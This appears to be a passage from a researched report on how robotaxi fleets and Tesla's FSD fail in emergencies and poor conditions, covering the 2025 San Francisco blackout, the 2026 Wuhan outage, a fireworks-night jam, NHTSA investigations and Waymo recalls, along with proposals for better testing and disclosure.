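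These trials tested receivers and phones, not automated driving. Waymo's cars can also locate themselves with lidar and a stored map, so a more demanding test would jam the satellite signal while heavy rain degraded the lidar. It would then measure how far the car's estimated position drifted and whether the car stopped safely.

### What robotaxi developers publish

A company can truthfully say that it tests its cars in rain without revealing how they performed. A useful result gives the conditions, the number of runs, the number of failures and the software version. AAA reported failure rates at stated speeds in its trial. Waymo's descriptions of its lens cleaning and of radar in fog explain how the system should work but include no failure rates from trials with dirty lenses or in dense fog.

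Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the December 2025 blackout, has a similar gap. The company designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation first. Waymo says this approach was effective in earlier, smaller outages, but not how many outages there were or how long the cars waited. It reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the blackout, but not how many crossings needed an agent's help. After the blackout, it announced a software update that would let cars cross dark junctions more decisively, but it gave no test results for that either.

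Published track results would not be conclusive if the company chose the tests, because it could leave out the ones its cars fail. Euro NCAP's method for its standard tests would partly solve this problem. The manufacturer predicts how its car will perform at each combination of speed and impact position, and testers check a random selection. A robotaxi company could likewise predict its cars' stopping performance at several levels of rain, fog and sensor blockage, and let an outside laboratory choose which predictions to check.

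### Causing failures in a running service

Operators of large computer services sometimes cause failures on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix made it widely known with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's own servers at random. Engineers first predict what will happen, for example that customers will notice nothing if one server stops. They limit the share of the service that the experiment can affect, cause the failure, and compare the outcome with the prediction. If the failure starts to affect customers badly, the engineers end the experiment and restore the server.

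A robotaxi fleet depends on servers too, but some of its failures can injure people. The following division keeps the experiments away from moving traffic wherever a failure could change how a car drives:

| Part of the service | Failure to cause | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trip assignment | Switch off one of several servers | Live service, for a small share of new trips |
| Software and map distribution | Delay or interrupt an update | Parked cars |
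| Mobile network | Slow or cut the connection | Parked cars, then moving cars on a closed track |
| Remote assistance | Add artificial requests | Live centre, with agents reserved for real requests |
| Sensors | Blank or corrupt the data | A copy of the data that has no effect on driving, or a closed track |
| Traffic signals | Cut the power | Closed track |

Cutting a robotaxi's connection in ordinary traffic would be dangerous even if the car behaved as designed. It might stop in a lane, where another driver could hit it or an ambulance could get stuck behind it. Engineers can usually restore a web server within seconds, but restoring a car's connection does not undo a collision. Other road users have also not agreed to take part in the test.

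An experiment limited to a small share of a fleet can miss a failure caused by overload. In the earlier example, 70 remote agents who each need thirty seconds per request can together answer 140 requests a minute. Suppose they normally receive 20, and an experiment makes 1% of a fleet of 3,000 cars send one extra request a minute. The load rises to 50, nobody waits, and the experiment succeeds. But if a blackout later makes 700 cars ask for help in the same minute, the load is about five times what the agents can handle.

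Artificial requests avoid the problem because they increase the load without involving more cars. An operator could replay recorded scenes of dark junctions to its agents, increase the number until answers became too slow, and publish that number. A reserved group of agents would handle real requests throughout. The test would not reproduce every part of a blackout, such as possible congestion on the mobile network, but it would measure the capacity that remained undisclosed after Markey's inquiry.

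### Emergency exercises with cities

Operators and cities also need to test how their staff work together. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through a scripted emergency and decide what each would do. A more realistic exercise uses the actual telephone lines and control rooms, and an on-road exercise adds vehicles. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (February 2026) asked California's regulators to require tabletop exercises and, where public agencies request them, on-road ones. The agency wants the requirements to increase with the size of an operator's fleet and service area.

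Two web searches for emergency exercises involving Waymo since December 2025 found none. Waymo may have held exercises without announcing them, and the searches did not cover other operators.

The public documents from that period describe plans and training instead. Waymo said it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars and would improve its emergency procedures with San Francisco. Such training teaches a firefighter how to move one car, but doesn't test whether the company can answer many calls at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling urgent problems first, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet, or when it would add capacity.

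A city could test a company's hotline cheaply and without any cars on the road. Its dispatchers could place a set number of calls within an hour and record how long each took to reach someone who could act. San Francisco had a reason to try this before the blackout. According to SFMTA, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, city dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

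An earthquake would be a harder test, because it could damage roads, cut the power and disrupt communications at the same time. After the blackout, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand some proof that operators could handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). A city can't rehearse one at full scale on open streets, but it could close a few streets, disconnect a small group of robotaxis there and time how long staff took to clear a path for a fire engine. Meanwhile, the assistance centre would handle simulated requests from the rest of the fleet.

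## City-wide stoppages of robotaxi fleets

Public evidence of how a whole robotaxi fleet behaves in an emergency comes from events that nobody planned as tests. The best documented is the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services in the state, questioned Waymo about it. On 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission a count and a timeline in a written filing.

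### How the blackout stopped the cars

The filing gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote assistance begin to far exceed their usual number |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
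| 11 pm | End of the period covered by Waymo's figures |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. If a car first requests confirmation from a remote agent, it waits for the reply, which usually comes promptly. According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble with dark junctions during the first hours of the blackout.

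From about 5 pm, requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, so replies took longer and some cars waited at junctions. Each waiting car held up the traffic behind it, which could include other Waymos. These delays did not require a broken sensor or a software crash. The cars all followed the same rule and relied on the same 70 or so agents, who work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

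The filing gives no reason for the surge at 5 pm. At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026, Waymo's managers cited the scale of the blackout and the fact that it lasted into the evening. The sun also sets at around 5 pm in San Francisco in late December, so poor light may have made the cars' perception systems less certain, but Waymo has published nothing to confirm this.

The mobile network may have added to the delays. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, whereas Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. A complete loss of connection can't be the whole explanation, because the surge of requests did reach Waymo. Soon after the blackout, Smith raised the possibility that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage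 of agents alone. For example, answering a car achieves nothing if it is stuck behind another car that is still waiting for an answer. Waymo's figures don't show how much of the delay came from each cause.

Waymo suspended service almost six hours after the first traffic signals went dark. Its managers gave the supervisors two reasons for the delay, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and Waymo did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

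An operator that suspends its service still has to get its cars off the road. Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Pictures of these parked cars circulated online alongside pictures of cars stalled in junctions and, as Gizmodo points out, made the stoppage look worse than it was.

### What the stoppage count includes

California defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help, such as remote assistance. Waymo logged 1,593 of these events in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, an average of 1.9 for each of the 829 cars that entered it. SFCTA mistakenly described these events as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice the number of cars that entered the area.

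Waymo objects to using the count as a measure of its effect on traffic. It says not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some may have been due to erratic drivers, congestion from the power cut, or routine conditions such as a crowded merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. It also argues that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received.

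The objection is partly right, because the count includes cars that had parked out of the way to wait for staff to collect them and blocked nobody. But the "stationary vehicle ahead" may have been another Waymo waiting for an agent, which is one way a blockage at a junction can spread. A comparison with an ordinary Saturday would show roughly how many stops the blackout added. Waymo should be able to make that comparison, since its quarterly reports to the CPUC include stoppage data, but it claims the data is confidential.

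The count also leaves out how long each stop lasted, so a two-minute stop on a quiet side street counts the same as a forty-minute stop in front of an ambulance. The judge in the CPUC's proceeding had asked how long the stoppages went on before Waymo took corrective action, and Waymo answered with a timeline but no durations. In March the company again declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. At the minimum of two minutes each, 1,593 stops add up to 53 hours, and the true total could be many times larger.

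Waymo emphasizes that its cars crossed at least 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings, which supports Waymo's claim that its cars handled most dark junctions successfully. However, the daily total combines several fairly calm hours with the evening, when replies were slow, so the share of crossings that went wrong could have been much higher after 5 pm. Hourly figures for requests, waiting times and stops would show the load at which the service began to fail.

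### What city staff experienced

In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car resumed driving by itself. Staff had to retrieve the rest by hand. SFCTA counts at least 63 such retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In January, Waymo's representative told the CPUC that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". That is accurate as a count, but it doesn't reflect how much harm a single blocked street can do.

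Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, told the March hearing that city dispatchers had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one of them had waited 53 minutes on hold. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of Fast Company's review of city records, adds that the calls took almost three hours in total. The average call therefore lasted less than six minutes and the 53-minute wait was exceptional, but a dispatcher with an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi can't know in advance how long a call will take.

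Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA. The two services evidently weren't separate enough, so the surge that left many cars stuck waiting also slowed the hotline when dispatchers needed it most. The five calls in June 2025 that took up 38 minutes were an earlier sign of this problem on a much smaller scale.

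The Fast Company material reports that six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocked a road at Alamo Square. Clusters like these matter more to a fire crew than the city-wide count, because seven cars can close a street that might stay passable with only one stopped there. The summary also reports a 40% rise in 911 calls that day. A blackout would increase emergency calls even in a city without robotaxis, so this figure can't measure Waymo's effect, but it shows how busy dispatchers were when they had to wait on hold.

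Waymo and the city gave different accounts of how much first responders had to do. Waymo knew of two occasions when first responders had switched off a car's automated driving and moved it themselves. Carroll said police officers had helped move Waymos at four or more junctions, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Her figure includes cases where officers called the company or a tow truck, so both accounts may be correct.

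Waymo describes the first hours as calm, but Carroll said her department had problems with the robotaxis "almost immediately". A record of when dispatchers made the 31 calls would probably show when the trouble began. If many came before 5 pm, Waymo failed to notice that its cars were already causing difficulty.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo said in December that the confirmation requests, which had worked in smaller outages, were a precaution from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current scale. The precaution suited a pilot but failed in a city-wide service, where hundreds of cars could reach dark traffic signals in the same evening.

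Waymo's main change lets it mark a whole region as blacked out and send that information to the cars. A car that meets a dark signal in such a region does not need to contact remote assistance, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the cause of the December queue and should help however large the fleet becomes. It works only if someone marks the right area and the message reaches the cars, so Waymo would need to send it before the mobile network fails.

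The change also removes a check that Waymo once thought worth having. If agents nearly always told the car to go ahead, the check added delay and very little safety, but if they often told it to wait, cars may now enter some junctions when they should not. Waymo could show how much safety the city has given up for shorter waits by publishing how often an agent's answer differed from what the car had planned to do.

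A second addition is an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In December such an alert would probably have sounded at about 5 pm, when the backlog was already forming, and it might have brought the suspension forward by up to an hour. Waymo had detected the first dark signals at noon, so an alert based on their number would have given its managers more time. It would also cause more false alarms when power returns quickly.

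Waymo promised the city a line of communication that stays open during large events, along with the hotline training described earlier. It also said its online programme had helped train 1,000 first responders in San Francisco. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that the company still seemed to expect first responders to provide roadside assistance and was only offering to train them better for it. Waymo says first responders asked for the ability to move its cars and that it doesn't want this to become the default. Participants at the hearing also discussed paying workers from companies such as the food-delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars. This would spare firefighters, but the helpers would have to get through the same traffic.

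All of these changes came after the event. The outage message applies only to dark signals, so it does not help a car that meets a closed road, a crowd or, as in the San Francisco storm that Engadget reported, a flooded street.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The stoppage in Wuhan had no visible trigger in the streets. At about 9 pm, police began receiving reports that driverless cars had stopped in traffic. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. A preliminary police investigation indicated that a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 of them and that nobody was injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Police did not explain what had malfunctioned, and Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reported that the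 cause was still under investigation.

One passenger told Chinese reporters that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and the app continued to show the trip as active. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. His journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took almost two hours. Another passenger's screen displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and that passenger got out alone.

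The two messages suggest different faults, and neither is good evidence of the cause. A car that loses contact with its servers may display a general malfunction message, and a recorded announcement may repeat whatever the operator first suspected. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. He inferred this from the simultaneous stops, within days of the event and without access to Baidu's records.

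In July a Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated the same theory as fact without citing an official finding. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them in place. Wuhan's police do not appear to have published a final result, so the network explanation remains plausible but unconfirmed.

The size of the fleet could help narrow down the cause. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, reports more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars in Wuhan, while the Los Angeles Times puts the number in the hundreds. If 1,000 cars were carrying passengers that evening and 100 stopped, the fault affected one in ten, which might suggest a problem with one group of servers or one version of the software. If only about 100 were on the road, it affected nearly all of them.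 Baidu would know how many cars were running and how many stopped, but it had made no public comment when these reports appeared.

Officials said nobody was injured, but that doesn't mean the stop was safe. Videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stationary cars, according to Wang. A car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road depends on every driver behind it noticing in time. The fault happened at night, when traffic moves faster than in rush hour but drivers see obstacles later.

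Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. One passenger's account suggests that at least his car could still do so, since it left the main carriageway after the emergency call system responded. Presumably its sensors and steering were working, and it had stopped in the lane because of its fallback rules. Aurora, Waymo and Zoox told Senator Markey that their vehicles can pull over without a connection. Baidu's cars run different software, so the Wuhan event doesn't show that these claims are wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for test results.

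Reports also conflict about what happened afterwards. Apollo Go's customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed, while the July commentary says the whole service was suspended from 1 April. It adds that most of the cars were under covers in remote car parks a hundred days after the failure. Waymo resumed service within a day of the San Francisco blackout. The difference may partly reflect different regulators, but Waymo was also able to explain publicly what had gone wrong.

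### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco on Independence Day, even though the power was on and Waymo reported no system failure. More than 100,000 people had gone to the waterfront for the fireworks. The city had arranged a geofence, a virtual boundary intended to manage traffic in the area, and the fire chief, Dean Crispen, said Waymo also had a team that could take manual control of stuck cars.

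The city's emergency management department later wrote that it had received reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the 9:30 pm show. Several had run out of battery, and the traffic held up the tow trucks. The Star, citing the department's letter, reports that clearing them took two hours. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours.

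The number of stranded cars is uncertain. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens near the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put the number at around a dozen. The higher figure may include cars that were only stuck in the jam. Both reports describe the jam after the fireworks, so the stoppages the city recorded in the early evening may have been a separate wave.

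Waymo acknowledged that its cars had contributed to congestion but named several other causes, telling Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had played a part. This explanation is partly reasonable, since thousands of human drivers were stuck too. But a human driver who runs low on power or meets a closed street can turn round, follow a police officer's gestures or push the car to the kerb. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) reports that onlookers saw Waymos stand still for up to 20 minutes, and that drivers who got out to complain found nobody at the wheel.

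Most of the cars that stopped in December drove away as soon as they got an answer or the traffic cleared, whereas each car with a dead battery in July needed a crew or a tow truck. An electric car uses little energy to stand still, but a robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning keep drawing power. Once the battery is empty, a remote agent's advice cannot get the car moving. Requiring a minimum battery level for any car entering a crowded event area would be an inexpensive precaution. An operator can set that level by measuring how much energy a stationary car uses in an hour and multiplying by the number of hours in the longest jam it expects.

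In his letter to the state after the July jam, Lurie warned that stalled vehicles could block fire engines and ambulances in the same way during a major emergency. He asked for rules that would, among other things, require companies to show through testing that their cars can handle large public events.

### Earlier stoppages by Cruise

San Francisco had seen smaller versions of these events while the services were still limited. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, began selling driverless rides in June 2022, but only between 10 pm and 6 am. By January 2023 city officials were complaining to the CPUC that automated cars had interfered with traffic and public transport, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). They asked for "further restraint and demonstrated improved performance" before any expansion.

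In August 2023, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped together in the North Beach district. Cruise blamed a music festival elsewhere in the city, whose crowds had overloaded the mobile network. If Cruise was right, the cars all depended on a connection that they needed most when many other people were using it. A larger operator could have tested well before the blackout for a local surge in demand that slows the link to remote assistance for every car in the area.

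### Why one remedy would not have prevented them all

The three large events of 2025 and 2026 looked alike from the street, with empty cars blocking traffic, but they had different causes:

| | Blackout, San Francisco | System failure, Wuhan | Fireworks jam, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Power cut to traffic signals | Unconfirmed | Crowds, congestion and road closures |
| Shared dependency | Confirmation rule and remote agents | Possibly the link to Baidu's servers | The same few streets |
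| Fallback | Wait at the junction for an answer | Stop on the spot, sometimes in a middle lane | Wait in traffic, in some cases until the battery was empty |
| Recovery | Over 96% of stops ended with the car driving on | Police and staff helped passengers, some after almost two hours | Crews and tow trucks took two to four hours |

More remote agents would have shortened the December backlog. If the cars in Wuhan lost their connection, more agents would not have helped there, because no request would have reached them. Those cars needed a way to leave the carriageway without help. In July, neither more agents nor a better connection could have made room in a packed street. The useful decisions had to be made before the crowd arrived, such as how many cars to send into the area and how much charge they should have.

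A test that only repeats the last failure will miss a different one. Waymo's outage message might work perfectly in another blackout, but that would not show how the cars would handle a crowd or a lost connection. A more demanding exercise, such as a simulated earthquake, would combine all three conditions and require the cars to clear the junctions with the software and battery charge they already had.

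If a fleet passes or fails based on the longest time that any street stays closed to a fire engine, Waymo could calculate its result for 20 December from its own records, because it knows where and when each of the 1,593 stops happened.

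## Defect investigations, recalls and operating bans

When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) suspects a safety defect, it can order a carmaker to hand over records the company would otherwise keep private, including test results, crash data, internal emails and drafts. An investigation may start with a preliminary evaluation and move up to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA closes the case or pushes for a recall.

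A company can recall driving software without bringing any car to a workshop. It can send out an update and file a report with NHTSA that describes the defect, how the company learned of it and the remedy. Companies seldom publish their failed tests, but a recall report can list failures on public roads by date and place.

### How a crash reaches the regulator

NHTSA learns of many crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. It can include a crash in fog in an investigation only if the company knows its software was running, someone reports the crash, and someone records the fog. Crash reports also exclude drives on which the car warned its driver in time to avoid a crash.

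Gaps in a company's data can hide crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its own data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) warns that this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA (2025) also opened an audit of possible delays in Tesla's crash reports. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

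Crashes selected in this way can prove that a failure happens and show how it unfolds, but not how often it happens. A handful of crashes in fog could come from a warning system that usually fails or from one that almost never does. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles its cars drove each month in each driving mode, but those totals would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

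Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It uses only cameras to sense the road ahead. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone.

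NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes and planned to examine six more incidents. The number of vehicles in the case had risen to 3,203,754, which counts cars with the software whether or not they have shown the defect.

NHTSA had also narrowed the suspected defect. In 2024 it asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. The 2026 analysis concerns whether the software detects that its view has degraded and warns the driver in time.

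### What degradation detection has to do

Degradation detection software monitors whether a system's inputs are still good enough for it to work. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent it from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

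A correct warning is useful only if it comes early enough. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 97 metres to stop. The warning therefore has to come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach the other vehicle, and earlier if the driver has been looking elsewhere. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, neither the camera nor the driver can see the vehicle at that distance, so the monitor has to respond to the fog before any obstacle is visible.

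In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The perception software and the monitor meant to detect its failures had therefore both failed in the same conditions.

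Making the monitor more sensitive would produce more false alarms. Suppose dangerous glare occurs in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the monitor detects 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so drivers might learn to ignore it. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the audible chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any study of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

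These findings apply to robotaxis only in part, because the systems investigated need a driver. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its monitor has to make the car slow down or stop by itself. The investigation covers only the supervised versions of FSD and the earlier beta, not Tesla's driverless service.

NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla whether 15 public statements and videos matched the system's real abilities. One was a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

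### The records NHTSA requested

The July letter contains 24 requests. Several of them ask for the kind of evidence that published benchmarks cannot supply about a car already on sale:

| Record requested | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Maximum distance for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the car can see far enough for its speed |
| Time from an obstruction's appearance to its recognition, the alert and FSD's disengagement | Whether the driver had time to act |
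| Correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the monitoring software | Whether an update improved detection or only changed how readily it warns |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data | Whether Tesla tested the conditions found in the crashes |
| Expected and actual reduction in crashes after each update | Whether the changes worked on the road |

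NHTSA asked Tesla for the visibility range or fog density for each result, where Tesla knew it. Those figures would allow comparison with tests in a fog chamber, where technicians measure the same quantities. NHTSA also requested any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone.

NHTSA also requested emails, test records and validation work related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers tested or concluded.

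### Tesla's reply and the state of the case

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to its degradation detection the next day. Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and found that the update might have affected three of them if it had been installed.

According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. That may be true, but better processing cannot recover light that thick dust or fog has blocked. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update to its degradation detection or which cars had it.

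Outsiders cannot check most of Tesla's evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla sought confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight reported incidents. The company argues that releasing the data would expose how its software works and how it investigates incidents. Those are genuine commercial interests, but a failure rate in fog would reveal much less about the software than source code or internal logs.

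Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. On 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The postponed answers include the test results, the crash data and the material on "Radar Saves Us". The investigation was still open when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it in October, and NHTSA had not yet announced whether it would seek a recall.

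### Scenes detected but misjudged

Poor visibility can cause a car to make mistakes, but so can software that fails to recognise something important in good sensor data, or that recognises it and still chooses the wrong action. A cleaner lens or a second lidar would not solve either of these software problems.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. They then drove on before the bus switched off its lights or retracted the arm. The cars had responded to the bus, so the fault lay in deciding when to move again.

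A similar failure occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Cameras and lidar mainly register the water's surface, which makes it hard to judge whether the water is too deep to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

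Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to use weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. As noted earlier, it paused in San Francisco in November after cars got stuck in water. These events don't prove that the April restriction failed, since it applied only to higher-speed roads and the later floods may have been on slower ones. But they show that this kind of restriction protects a car only where someone has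 foreseen the flood.

If a rule made cars stop for any standing water, hundreds of them might stop in a heavy storm at puddles they could have crossed, and they could fill the streets as robotaxis did during the blackout. Engineers therefore have to test the decision to stop in both shallow and deep water, and with many cars in the same storm.

### A repair and its recurrence on the freeway

Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones provide a rare public test of a repair. The dates up to June come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the November dates from Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*:

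| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo records six incidents in Phoenix in which cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
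| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All its driverless cars have the new software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on US Route 101 |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The return in June was gradual, which may be why Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates it to July.

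The May incidents differed from those in April. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise signs marking a ramp closure, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones that marked a closed lane beside them. Better information about planned ramp closures, one of the changes after April, would not necessarily have stopped a car from crossing a line of cones. One passenger told CBS News that in May his car sped up as it passed construction signs, with police in the distance.

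Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day, which suggests a common cause in their shared software. Sharing software also makes repairs faster, as when Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet within two weeks, but an inadequate update would go to every car too.

### The stated cause

According to Waymo, the cars entered the closed lanes in May because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, because in the first the car recognises the closure but enters the lane anyway to avoid another hazard. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars had each fault, and it left blank the form's separate field for describing the cause.

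Simulation could distinguish a failure to recognize the closure from a fault in how the car ranks hazards. Engineers could replay a recorded approach to the cones and give the planning software a correct description of the closure. If the car still entered the lane, the fault would be in how it ranks hazards. If it stayed out, the original error was probably one of recognition. Nascimento and colleagues did the reverse by removing vehicles that were present from the list their simulated car received.

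The remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo outlined it briefly in its first recall filing on 17 June and gave details in an amended report on 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and made remote assistance staff better able to help a car that enters one. Slowing the car is a sensible precaution because it can reduce the danger even when the software recognises a zone late. Neither version of the report includes test results for the new software.

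### What happened after the repair

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, as described in the first section. The Burlingame incident is the clearer recurrence because part of Waymo's June software repair may not have applied to a traffic break on an open freeway. That part improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

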